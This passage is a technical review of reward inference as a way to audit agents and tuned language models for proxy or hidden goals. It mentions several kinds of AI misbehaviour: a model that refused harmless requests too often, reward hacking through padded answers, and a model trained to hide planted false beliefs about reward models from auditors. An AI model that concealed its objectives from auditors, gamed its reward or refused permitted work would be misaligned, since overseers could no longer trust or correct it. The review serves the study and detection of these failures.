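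Randomly generated levels cause a further problem. In adversarial IRL, the discriminator has to tell the expert's behaviour from the imitator's. If the expert's 40 recordings come from 40 particular levels and the imitator plays on others, the discriminator can succeed by recognising the levels, and the learned reward then carries no information about the goal. *Demonstration-efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* solved this by having the imitator play on the expert's levels while the reward network learns. In a game of connected rooms, 40 levels with one recording each gave a reward that also worked on new levels, whereas 30 were too few. When the imitator did not play on the expert's levels, 100 recordings failed and 1,000 were needed. However, these networks read maps that label each tile by type, while the Atari experiments used pixels but no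 randomly generated levels. The coin agent combines pixels with randomly generated levels, so it presents both difficulties.

### Rewards that fit only the recorded states

A neural reward can overfit the recordings even when the input is simple. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave several IRL methods four recordings of a point moving to the centre of a plane, each from a different direction. The maximum-entropy methods learned an X-shaped reward, high along the four recorded paths and low elsewhere. An agent that started somewhere new received almost no guidance and finished far from the centre.

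Their alternative trains a policy on the current reward, compares the policy's actions with the recorded ones, and adjusts the reward to bring them closer. Because the policy explores while it learns, the reward also has to be informative away from the recorded paths. The learned reward increased towards the centre from every side. In a harder task, a robot arm had to reach goals spread over a much larger region than in the recordings. New agents trained on this reward succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 34% for agents trained on the adversarial IRL reward. Both methods had succeeded at least 96% of the time in the original region, so a test there would not have revealed the difference.

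The X-shaped reward was partly right. All four paths met at the centre, and when Szot and colleagues trained an agent on the adversarial IRL reward for three times as long, it reached the centre. But reading an inferred reward directly is risky in an audit. A reward inferred from the coin agent's usual route could be high along the whole route, and an auditor might mistake the route for the goal.

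In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) trained new agents from scratch on rewards from standard deep IRL. The agents did far worse than the expert, even in the environment where the expert was recorded, and a simulated four-legged robot ended up with a negative score. Deep IRL methods update the reward and the imitator together in small steps, so the final reward only has to be useful to an imitator that is already nearly as good as the expert.

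Sapora and colleagues largely fixed this by training the discriminator on data from all earlier versions of the imitator, averaging the rewards of several discriminators, and occasionally restarting the imitator from scratch. They then added a shaping term to speed up learning. Agents trained on the new rewards also did better than direct copies of the expert when the robots' limbs had different lengths.

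An auditor can infer a reward from the coin agent, train a new agent on it, and see whether the new agent also runs past the coin. If the new agent learns nothing, the inferred goal might be wrong, or the reward might be hard to learn from. To check, the auditor can run the same procedure on an agent that trained with coins in random places and reliably collects them. If a new agent trained on that agent's inferred reward doesn't collect coins either, the fault is in the method.

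## When does inference return neither the training reward nor the proxy?

Inference can return the wrong reward even when the hypothesis class contains the agent's goal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a wrong behavioural model still gives a well-defined reward, which may not be the agent's own. An auditor therefore can't rule out failure because the reward is well defined, and the other signs to look for depend on the cause.

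### A wrong model of how the agent chooses

Skalse and Abate work out which errors in the behavioural model still allow inference to succeed, using two standards. The looser one requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the agent's own reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order. The table summarises their Theorems 56 to 59, which assume that the observer knows the dynamics and the discount factor.

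| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the full ranking right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the agent's likeliest action in every state is an optimal one and it never rules an action out | A wrong rationality parameter $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple rule | A wrong entropy weight $\alpha$ |

A wrong $\beta$ is harmless because it only rescales the inferred reward, as Villin and colleagues also show for entropy-maximising agents. If the agent's $\beta$ is 4 and the observer assumes 2, every inferred reward is twice its true value.

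However, the same $\beta$ has to apply in every state. Suppose the corridor agent's goal is the right end, and it steps right 99% of the time in cells 1 to 4 but only 60% of the time in cells 5 to 9, where it trained less. With a fixed $\beta$, the Boltzmann model can fit this behavior only if a wrong step is about 11 times as bad in cells 1 to 4 as in cells 5 to 9. The inferred reward still has the correct optimal policy, which is to go right everywhere. But it ranks imperfect policies wrongly, because one mistake in cell 2 counts as worse than ten in cell 7.

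The coin, maze and key agents trained with PPO, which belongs to the family of policy-gradient methods. People usually run these methods with a small bonus for random choices. O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues (2016), in *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning*, derive where such training settles if the policy stores a separate number for every state and action:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \exp\big(Q^{\pi}(s,a)/\alpha\big)$$

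Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and then following the agent's actual behavior, including its mistakes. The two standard noisy models use different values. The Boltzmann model uses $Q^*$, which assumes optimal actions from the next step on. The maximum causal entropy model adds the value of future randomness, but *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) explains that the usual entropy bonus doesn't train the policy to reach states where it will act randomly.

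For example, suppose an agent can take a safe route worth 0.9 or a ledge, where the right next step earns 1 and the wrong one earns −1. With $\alpha = 1$, the agent takes the wrong step on the ledge 12% of the time, so the ledge is worth 0.76 to it, and it takes the safe route 53% of the time. In the Boltzmann model the ledge is worth 1, so the inferred reward must include an extra 0.24 for the safe route to match this behavior. In the maximum causal entropy model the ledge is worth 1.13, and the extra reward must be 0.37. An auditor would report that the agent dislikes ledges, when it only accounts for its own mistakes. This case also breaks the condition for the looser standard, since the agent's most likely action is not the optimal one.

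The distortion shrinks with the bonus. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the agent almost never takes the wrong step, and all three models nearly agree. The bigger problem is that the formula covers only states the agent visits in training, and O'Donoghue and colleagues expect it to hold at best approximately for neural networks. An audit depends on distinguishing levels, which consist largely of states the agent has never visited, and no theorem determines how a PPO policy chooses actions there.

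How much damage does a slightly wrong model do? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one result in each direction. With continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to a very large error in the reward. The proof needs a demonstrator whose behaviour deviates from the model at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by chance. If the logarithm of each action's probability is a sufficiently curved, single-peaked function of the reward parameters, the expected error obeys

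$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times (\text{average KL divergence between the true and assumed policies})$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true reward, $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred one and $c$ measures the curvature. In gridworlds and a lunar landing game, with simulated biases and with real people, small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the reward.

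The bound is loose for reliable agents. In a single choice between two actions, $c$ is at most $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the agent picks the better action. So the factor $2/c$ is at least 22 for an agent that picks the better action 90% of the time, and at least 202 for one that does so 99% of the time.

Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic because they consider the worst case over all rewards. They prove that under any continuous behavioural model, two almost identical policies can come from rewards that are as far apart as possible (Theorem 72). Their proof uses nearly indifferent agents. If an agent steps right 51% of the time but the observer estimates 49%, the inferred goal flips from right to left. They suggest excluding rewards that are close to zero. An auditor can also read the exact probabilities from the network and distrust any preference inferred from nearly even probabilities.

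The Boltzmann model can also be tested directly. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives it from a few axioms and discusses when the main one, that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available, is inappropriate. Suppose an agent picks a red cross and a blue ring equally often, and the auditor adds a second, identical blue ring. Under the model, each object should now get a third of the choices. If the agent still picks the cross half the time, it is probably choosing between kinds of object, and scores based on the Boltzmann model will be misleading. The second ring should not lie on the way to either of the other objects, since that would change the value of the route.

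### Incompetence read as preference

The agent that trained on a yellow line occasionally got stuck in a corner of the maze. Suppose a coin-seeking agent that normally steps towards its target 90% of the time gets stuck the same way and pushes into a wall for 20 steps. These steps have probability $0.1^{20}$ if its goal is the coin and $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$ if its goal is that corner, so they favour the corner by about $10^{19}$ to 1.

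*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions this weakness of noisy-rationality models, that repeated mistakes mislead them. The calculation treats the steps as 20 independent mistakes. But Langosco and colleagues used feedforward networks, which have no memory, so an unchanged screen always produces the same action probabilities. The agent has made only one mistake, and counting each distinct screen once reduces the odds to 9 to 1. The auditor can then start a copy of the agent a few squares away. If its goal is the corner, it will go back there, and if it was stuck, it will probably head for the coin.

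Limited foresight causes a subtler error. In a gridworld in *Human irrationality* (2021), a simulated person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a reward at the bottom of the grid because a larger one at the top is too far away to affect the choice. An observer who assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. Across random environments and a driving task, the inferred reward was far less accurate when the observer assumed the wrong kind of irrationality than when the observer knew the right one. Moving the top reward closer, one square at a time, would expose the error. A short-sighted agent should switch to the top reward abruptly once it comes within range, whereas an agent that discounts the future should switch more gradually.

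Limited attention can also be mistaken for a preference. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) fits standard IRL to simulated decisions by a driver with limited attention. The penalties for hitting cones and parked cars are known, and only the bonuses for driving over ice are unknown. If the driver overlooked the ice while watching the cones, IRL would infer that the driver likes ice.

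Armstrong and Mindermann show that the difficulty is general. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward into a policy, so that $p(R) = \pi$. The planner represents all of the person's skill and irrationality. The observer knows the whole policy $\pi$ but neither $p$ nor $R$. They prove in Theorem 1 that every reward is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$.

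For a corridor agent that always steps right, all of the following descriptions fit perfectly:

| Reward | Planner |
| --- | --- |
| Reach the right end | Plans well |
| Reach the coin | Always steps right, whatever the reward |
| Avoid the right end | Picks the policy that is worst for its reward |
| Zero everywhere | Always steps right, whatever the reward |
| 1 for stepping right, 0 otherwise | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
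| −1 for stepping right, 0 otherwise | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Watching the agent in more environments doesn't remove this ambiguity, though it can distinguish "coin" from "right end" if we know the agent plans well.

A preference for simple explanations may not rule out the odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a reward and planner together by the length of the shortest program that outputs both. Any pair that fits can generate the policy, by running the planner on the reward. A few more short steps turn the policy into one of the last three rows of the table, so these pairs are about as simple as the simplest pair that fits (Proposition 7). Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner also makes the program only slightly longer, so "avoid the right end" is about as simple as "reach the right end" (Proposition 8). Both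 propositions assume a programming language in which those extra steps are short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the explanation a person would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the odd ones, because it has to describe each bias in detail.

They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a plausible reward or an approximately rational planner, and that behaviour alone can't supply them.

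They wrote about people, who can't be retrained to find out which of their choices were mistakes. An auditor has more ways to test a trained agent. In a maze, an agent that seeks the corner finds its way past walls in every direction, so poor navigation is not a good explanation if it ignores a piece of cheese at the end of an equally easy path. The developers can also use the provisional test of capability that Shah and colleagues propose. If a little further tuning on levels with moved cheese makes the agent collect it, the agent probably had the necessary skills already. They can also train the same network on varied levels to check that it can learn to recognise cheese at all. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured the preferences and capabilities of their maze agents separately for this kind of reason.

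The theorem still applies to these tests, because they only produce more behaviour, and a strange enough planner could be skilful on the way to the corner and helpless on the way to the cheese. The tests also need the normative assumption that skills an agent shows in pursuit of one target carry over to another. This assumption is much weaker than Boltzmann rationality, and it seems reasonable for navigation, where the agent faces the same walls either way. It is less safe for perception. An agent that has never needed to recognise cheese away from the corner may be unable to do so, and it would then appear indifferent to cheese.

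### Means read as ends

Inference can also mistake a means for an end, as with the key agent. An agent that wants keys only to open chests behaves much like one that values keys in themselves until there are more keys than chests. For the shield agent, the difference appears only once the monsters are gone.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse this confusion in reward learning from human choices. Their opening example is Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. They say that a learned reward $\hat r$ *conflates* reward and value if, up to shifting and rescaling,

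$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\, r + \beta V_*$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $V_*(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$, including future rewards, and $\beta$ is now the degree of conflation, between 0 and 1.

A common method of reward learning is to show people pairs of short clips and assume that they choose the clip with more reward. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also consider what is likely to happen after the clip ends. If the clips in each pair are single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant (Theorem 2). Collecting more choices does not make the method recover the true reward.

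Rewarding an agent for progress can stop it from finishing the task, as their three-state example shows. An agent waits in a common state, which it leaves with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. It then enters an instrumental state, where the reward is −1 per step. From there it can either stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a reward of $M$ and sends it back to the common state. With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or 0.19 per step. If the learned reward for the instrumental state is 1 instead of −1, staying there earns 1 per step, while cycling earns only 0.21. An agent that optimizes the learned reward therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible average. Any learned reward above about 0.2 for the instrumental state, which is 1% of the goal's reward, has the same effect.

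Inverse reinforcement learning is less prone to this error because its behavioural models use Q-values, which already include future rewards. It can still make the error if the observer underestimates how far ahead the agent looks. In the extreme case, where the observer assumes a discount factor of 0, the Boltzmann model ignores future rewards, so the inferred reward for each action is the agent's entire Q-value. A coin-seeking agent would then seem to be rewarded for every step towards the coin. Scores based only on which object an agent reaches first have the same weakness, since a key would score highly even if the agent sought it only to open a chest.

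Even with the right discount factor, individual reward values can be misleading. For example, if we apply potential shaping to a reward for chests, with the number of keys the agent holds as the potential, the shaping adds a positive term for picking up a key and a negative term for spending one. The agent's behaviour stays the same, but an auditor who looked only at the reward for picking up a key would conclude that the agent likes keys.

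Retraining can reveal when inference has mistaken a means for an end. In the example by Marklund and colleagues, this mistake is dangerous because the agent can't revisit the rewarding state often and can easily stay in a state that merely leads there. The same is true in CoinRun, where touching the coin ends the episode and the agent can stand next to the coin indefinitely. If a new agent trained on the inferred reward waits beside the coin without touching it, inference has probably made this mistake.

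MacDermott and colleagues prove a related limitation of the goal-directedness score in a theorem on *pseudo-terminal goals*. If an agent's decisions can affect a target only through certain intermediate variables, the agent's score with respect to those variables is at least as high as its score with respect to the target (Theorem 4.1). This is because a utility function over the intermediate variables can predict everything that one over the target can. In their example, a mouse can influence whether it gets the cheese only through its final position, so it appears at least as goal-directed towards positions as towards cheese.

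The theorem applies to keys and the agent's position together, provided these capture every way the agent's actions affect the chests. Keys alone aren't enough, since the agent also has to walk to the chest. A search for the best-scoring goal therefore gives no basis for preferring "open chests" to a suitable description in terms of keys and places. MacDermott and colleagues consider this an advantage because an observer can find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the long term. But an auditor can't identify the final goal from the high score until the means and the end require different actions, as they do when all the chests are open and fetching another key would have a downside for the agent.

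### No single goal

Sometimes an agent has no single goal for inference to recover. Dorn et al. found agents pursuing mixtures of goals in an environment where explicit instructions could specify some goals but not others. They propose that the agents treat subtle features of the environment as instructions, which they call *implicit goal conditioning*. For example, an agent might go for the cheese in mazes with one kind of layout and for the corner in the rest.

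An agent that goes to the cheese in 70% of mazes may have a weak preference for cheese, or its choice may depend on the maze's layout. With a weak preference, the chance that it goes to the cheese is about 70% in every maze. If its choice depends on the layout, the chance is close to 100% in some mazes and close to 0% in others.

The owner of the agent can tell these apart by replaying one maze ten times. An agent with a constant 70% preference would make the same choice all ten times in only about 3% of mazes, while an agent that follows the layout would nearly always do so. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* treats a low estimate of the rationality parameter as a warning sign. This estimate is more informative when the auditor computes it separately for each maze. If it is high for "cheese" in some mazes and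 high for "corner" in others, the agent is switching between goals. If it is low for both goals in every maze, the agent is either acting noisily or pursuing something else.

Repeated choices in the same maze are not conclusive, because a reliable agent that weighs distances would also repeat itself. The next step is to change a feature that should not matter to either goal, such as the colour of a distant wall, while keeping every distance the same. If the agent's choice changes, the agent is using that feature as a cue for what to do.

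An auditor can also create a mixture by accident. Some of the yellow-line agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained preferred a red line and others a green one. Pooling recordings from all of them would produce a single reward that is equal for red and green, and so describes none of the agents.

If the auditor finds the feature that determines which goal the agent pursues, they can fit a reward whose weights depend on it, such as a high weight on cheese in open mazes and on the corner in narrow ones. With enough added features, the reward could assign every maze its own goal, so the auditor should check that the feature also predicts the agent's choice in held-out mazes. If no feature does, the auditor can still report how often the agent pursues each goal, but can't predict which one it will pursue next.

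## Does reward inference work as an audit of language models?

The agents discussed so far moved through mazes and corridors, where each step affected what they could do next. Researchers who apply inverse reinforcement learning to language models usually drop this structure, so the model receives one prompt, writes one completion and receives one reward. The auditor therefore doesn't have to assume a transition function or discount factor, two assumptions that Skalse and Abate found dangerous to get wrong.

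The auditor also has the base model for comparison. Developers usually tune a base model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's judgements scores each completion. The auditor infers a reward from how the tuned model's completions differ from the base model's.

### One prompt, one completion

Tuning normally includes a penalty for drifting away from the base model. If the penalty has weight $\alpha$ and training runs to its optimum, the tuned model $\pi_T$ gives completion $o$ to prompt $p$ with probability

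$$\pi_T(o \mid p) = \frac{\pi_B(o \mid p)\,\exp\big(R(p,o)/\alpha\big)}{Z(p)}$$

where $\pi_B$ is the base model and $Z(p)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$R(p,o) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi_T(o \mid p)}{\pi_B(o \mid p)} + \alpha \log Z(p)$$

An auditor who can read both models' probabilities can therefore compute the reward up to a constant for each prompt. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that this constant is the only ambiguity under its version of this model. Potential shaping can't arise, because no state follows the completion.

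The formula gives a reward for any two models, even unrelated ones. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) applies it to the base versions of Llama and Gemma, which Meta and Google trained separately. It is the same kind of formula as $R = \alpha \log \pi$, which fits every policy, so a perfect fit is again no evidence of a goal. Anything that both models favour equally also cancels out, so the result describes what tuning changed and leaves out any goal the base model already had.

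The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of levels did for the coin agent. Suppose a developer penalises hostile text, but the model might have learned to avoid swear words instead. The table shows one prompt, with $\alpha = 1$ and a penalty of 2.

| Completion | Base model | Tuned model that avoids hostility | Tuned model that avoids swear words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friendly, no swear word | 50% | 68% | 68% |
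| Friendly, with a swear word | 20% | 27% | 4% |
| Hostile, no swear word | 20% | 4% | 27% |
| Hostile, with a swear word | 10% | 2% | 2% |

If the auditor's prompts only elicit completions of the first and last kinds, the auditor can't tell the two goals apart. Friendly swearing and polite insults distinguish them, as moving the coin does in CoinRun.

### Recovering a reward that is already known

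Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tuned two small language models, Pythia with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then fitted a new reward to pairs of completions, one from the model before tuning and one from after. The fitting procedure trained this reward to score the tuned model's completion higher by a margin, and penalised pairs in the wrong order more heavily. It adjusted only a single linear layer on top of the untuned model's internal representation.

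The inferred rewards classified toxic and non-toxic sentences with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one, both slightly better than the training reward. That is a good result for a toxicity detector but an odd one for an audit, because the inferred rewards must differ from the training reward to outperform it. The accuracy score measures agreement with human labels, not with the tuned model's goal.

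The choice of pairs makes this worse. In a preliminary demonstration, Joselowitz and colleagues used the tuned model's non-toxic outputs as good examples and the untuned model's toxic outputs as bad ones, and they describe the pairs in their main method the same way. Sorting the outputs by toxicity builds the distinction that the method is supposed to find into the data. If tuning had taught the model to write about the weather whatever the prompt, comparing its non-toxic outputs with toxic ones would still yield a reward that separates toxic from non-toxic text.

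They also retrained the untuned models on the inferred rewards. For the 70-million-parameter model, the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts fell from 12.38% to 6.15%, compared with 6.71% after the original tuning. For the larger model, the original tuning had lowered this probability only from 23.65% to 22.16%, so the 22.29% reached with the inferred reward is weak evidence of how well that reward works.

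The tuning runs that went badly are the closest thing in the study to a model that learned the wrong goal. In one, the inferred reward for the smaller model was right 50% of the time, and its average scores for toxic and non-toxic sentences were almost identical (about 406 and 407). Retraining on a poor reward raised that model's toxicity to 16.51%. Joselowitz and colleagues treat this as a diagnosis of poor tuning. It could be, but a model that had learned nothing, a model that had learned something unrelated to toxicity and a failed inference would all produce the same flat scores. They did not test what the badly tuned models were doing instead.

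Joselowitz and colleagues also found the usual ambiguity. Sixty rounds of training produced 60 reward models, and eight of them performed about equally well but differed in how much they punished toxic text and rewarded harmless text. This is a problem for someone who wants to know what one particular model learned, though Joselowitz and colleagues call it a strength because a practitioner can choose the reward that suits the task.

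### A distribution over rewards

Members of the same group then built a Bayesian version. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, tested seven models from Pythia-70M up to Llama-3.1-8B. The reward is again a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, with the restrictions that any listed features bring. The weights have a Gaussian prior, and the chance that the tuned model's completion is the better of a pair is

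$$P(o^+ \succ o^-) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\theta^\top(\phi(o^+) - \phi(o^-))\big)}$$

up to a fixed scale. This is the Boltzmann-rational model for a choice between two options. Bou and colleagues approximate the posterior by a Gaussian in which all the weights are independent.

They split the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. The inferred reward ordered about 75% of pairs correctly for Llama-3.2-1B and 77% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a separate helpfulness task, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%.

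The most convincing result came from retraining. A model tuned on the first-round reward learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Models tuned on the rewards from rounds two to five wrote fluent text, and their toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. So the later rewards were complete enough to train on, which an accuracy score alone would not have shown.

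But Bou and colleagues count the audit as successful if a model retrained on the inferred reward behaves like a reference model trained on the true reward. If a tuned model had learned to avoid swear words and the inference correctly identified this, the retrained model would still differ from the reference model on polite insults, and the audit would count as a failure. The retrained model should be compared with the tuned model under audit.

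They also inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts to test whether the method could detect shortcuts. The variance of the inferred reward distinguished completions of prompts that had the keywords from completions of prompts that didn't, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The toxicity score alone reached 0.55 to 0.58. The keywords were in the prompts, and nobody had trained a model to respond to them, so this did not test for a proxy goal.

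The formula for the variance shows what the probe measures. With independent weights, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}[R(o)] = \sum_j \sigma_j^2\, \phi_j(o)^2$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the uncertainty about weight $j$. This depends on the features of the text and on nothing the tuned model did in response to the keyword. Because the features are standardised, it grows with distance from the centre of the training data. Bou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance and such a distance, much of which follows from the formula. The probe can warn an auditor that a text is unusual, which is useful, but it can't reveal that the model has learned a shortcut.

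### What a narrowing posterior shows

Bou and colleagues measure progress by the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, roughly the logarithm of the volume of rewards that remain plausible. It fell in every round, from −196 after one round to −897 after five, and they interpret this as evidence that the reward was becoming less ambiguous. This interpretation has three problems.

**The true goal may lie outside the class of rewards the auditor considers.** Suppose the tuned model's goal is to write short completions, and the auditor's only feature is whether a completion is the less toxic of the pair. The tuned model always writes the shorter one, which is the less toxic one 70% of the time. With a standard normal prior, 100 pairs give the toxicity weight a value of about 0.8, give or take 0.2. After 10,000 pairs it is 0.85, give or take 0.02, so the posterior is ten times narrower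 around a goal the model doesn't have.

Brunel (2026) shows in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* that when the log-likelihood and log-prior are both concave, as they are here, the posterior concentrates on the member of the class whose predictions come closest to the data, whether or not the class contains the true model.

Bou and colleagues also check calibration, but this doesn't expose the error, because the inferred reward correctly predicts that the tuned model will write the less toxic completion 70% of the time. To detect the error, the auditor would need to include length as a feature or use prompts on which the shorter completion is more toxic.

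**Two goals may always go together.** If the reward class includes both features, and the shorter completion is always the less toxic one in the auditor's data, the data determine only the sum of the two weights, as with the coin and the right-hand end. With 10,000 pairs in which the tuned model writes the shorter, less toxic completion 89% of the time, the log-determinant of the exact posterior covariance falls from 0 to about −7.6, but the uncertainty about the difference between the weights is the same as in the prior.

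The independence assumption hides even that uncertainty. Each weight has a standard deviation of about 0.7 in the exact posterior, but only 0.03 in the best Gaussian approximation with independent weights. An auditor using this approximation would report that the model weights toxicity and brevity equally, to within a few percent, even though a reward based only on toxicity or only on brevity would fit the data just as well.

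**Contradictory data also narrow the posterior**, although Bou and colleagues suggest that it would widen and so flag the conflict. In this model, a pair that the reward predicts with probability $q$ adds at most $q(1-q)$ to the precision of a weight. This bound is largest when $q$ is 0.5, so the posterior gets narrower as the evidence conflicts more. After 100 pairs that all test one feature, the standard deviation is 0.29 if 90% of them point the same way, and 0.20 if they split evenly.

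It is also unclear what the drop from −196 to −897 measures. Bayes' theorem gives the same posterior whether the pairs arrive in five rounds or all at once, so if the single round used all the pairs, the gap must come from the approximation, for instance from running the optimiser five times as long. If the single round used a fifth of the pairs, the gap may reflect only the amount of data. Pairwise accuracy hardly changed (0.760 for one round and 0.752 for five), although the score for single texts improved. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in Llama-3.2-1B's hidden state, the drop amounts to a fall of about 16% in the standard deviation of each weight.

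An auditor with this posterior should check its width along the contrast of interest, such as the toxicity weight minus the brevity weight, and should include the correlations between weights when computing that width. This addresses the second problem, but only predictions on new kinds of prompt can address the first.

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) concentrates the fitting on near-ties and on pairs that the inferred reward gets wrong, and reports better results on detoxified models than earlier methods. An auditor could start by reading the wrongly ranked pairs by hand. If the tuned model's choices in them have something in common, such as length, the reward class is probably missing a feature.

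### When the training reward is at fault

Beigi and colleagues aimed to detect models that do something their developers dislike. They train a reward network to tell one completion from the tuned model apart from four completions from the base model. The base model's probabilities and the term $Z(p)$ cancel, so the method needs only samples from the two models.

They first tested it with five known reward models and Llama-2-7B. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards was 0.81 to 0.89, though the introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, which doesn't match the results. Policies retrained on the inferred rewards were hard to tell from the tuned originals, winning 45.8% to 49.2% of head-to-head comparisons. In another comparison, training a policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward, came slightly closer to the original, with 49.6% against 48.1%. The argument for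 inferring a reward is that people can inspect it.

Beigi and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits the reward network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. This lets them measure each feature's contribution to the reward separately. To find the features responsible for bad behaviour, they look for those whose contributions are unusually large in examples of that behaviour. In a model that padded its answers, they found 22 such features, covering things like restatement and needless caveats. In a model that refused too often, they found 19, mostly refusal phrases and hedging.

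The total contribution of these features identified bad outputs with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for simple rules such as checking length. Penalising the features in a further round of tuning cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2% without making the model more likely to answer harmful ones.

This succeeds at repairing models, but it is limited evidence about goal misgeneralization. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the bad behaviour, so someone must already know what the model is doing wrong. The rules it outperformed did not use those labels, so a classifier trained on the same labels would have been a fairer comparison.

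The second limit is that Beigi and colleagues study reward hacking, which results from reward misspecification. Their reward models wrongly favour features such as length, so an inferred reward that includes length reproduces the training reward, including its flaw.

| Study | What counted as success | How a correctly inferred proxy would score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Separating toxic from non-toxic text | As a poor reward, wherever the proxy and toxicity disagree |
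| Bou and colleagues | Retraining that matches a model trained on the true reward | As a failed audit, if the retrained model behaves differently |
| Beigi and colleagues, known rewards | Correlation with the true reward | As a low correlation |
| Beigi and colleagues, reward hacking | Detecting bad outputs of a known kind | As a success, if someone has labelled examples of it |

None of the three planted a proxy goal in a model trained on a correct reward and then checked whether the inference found it.

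### Models with planted objectives

Other researchers have planted hidden objectives in models and audited them without reward inference. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game with a model that had learned 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, for example that they favor recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate. Further training taught the model to hide what it had learned. Teams then tried to find out what was wrong with it, and some failed even after tens of hours of work.

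In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) examined an open replication of this model, built on Llama 3.3 70B. Their method runs the base and tuned models over ordinary text, finds the words whose scores tuning raised most at each position, and counts how often each one comes up. The results included words related to at least a third of the 52 biases, such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language.

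This is close to inferring a reward from the two models' probabilities one word at a time, although Kocher and colleagues don't infer one. The output shows topics rather than goals. An auditor who sees "Kotlin" would know to look at Kotlin code, but not that the model believes reward models penalise one particular feature of it. The output also depends on the reference text. A bias about colour words in Spanish answers came up only when Kocher and colleagues used Spanish or multilingual text.

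*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) first checked whether 13 models from AuditBench, a collection of models with planted behaviours, behaved as documented. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model did. Only seven passed. The paper's method, which fine-tunes a small number of parameters, worked on all seven. A trial of reward inference would need the same check, because failing to find a goal the model never acquired would not show that reward inference doesn't work.

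As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run reward inference on a language model with a deliberately planted objective.

### Agents and forced choices

Work from the second half of 2026 has returned to agents that take several steps. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b walk through a small grid, fetch a key and unlock a door. They recorded 200 attempts with 3,194 decisions in total. Their inference method computes a value for each state from the model's internal activity and assumes that the agent prefers moves to higher-value states.

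The fitted values predicted 45.2% of the agent's moves in new states when it reasoned first and 29.2% when it didn't. Guessing among the four possible moves would be right 25% of the time. The same procedure did much better on a perfect planner. In a separate four-room experiment, it predicted 96.0% of the planner's moves and 45.4% of the agent's.

Okcu and colleagues suggest that the low figure may reflect an agent that often has the information it needs but fails to act on it. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, the model correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. An auditor who saw only the figure might conclude instead that the agent had a strange goal or none. Even a good fit would need careful interpretation, because a method that looks only one move ahead can mistake a means for the goal itself.

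Forced choices are easier to fit. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven language models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, but it reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behavior. A ranking that predicts which option a model says it prefers may not predict what the model does when it has a task. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. They found stable preferences, many of which the training objectives don't explain. If this result holds, comparing an inferred reward with the training reward will reveal mismatches in ordinary models, and an auditor will have to decide which of them matter.

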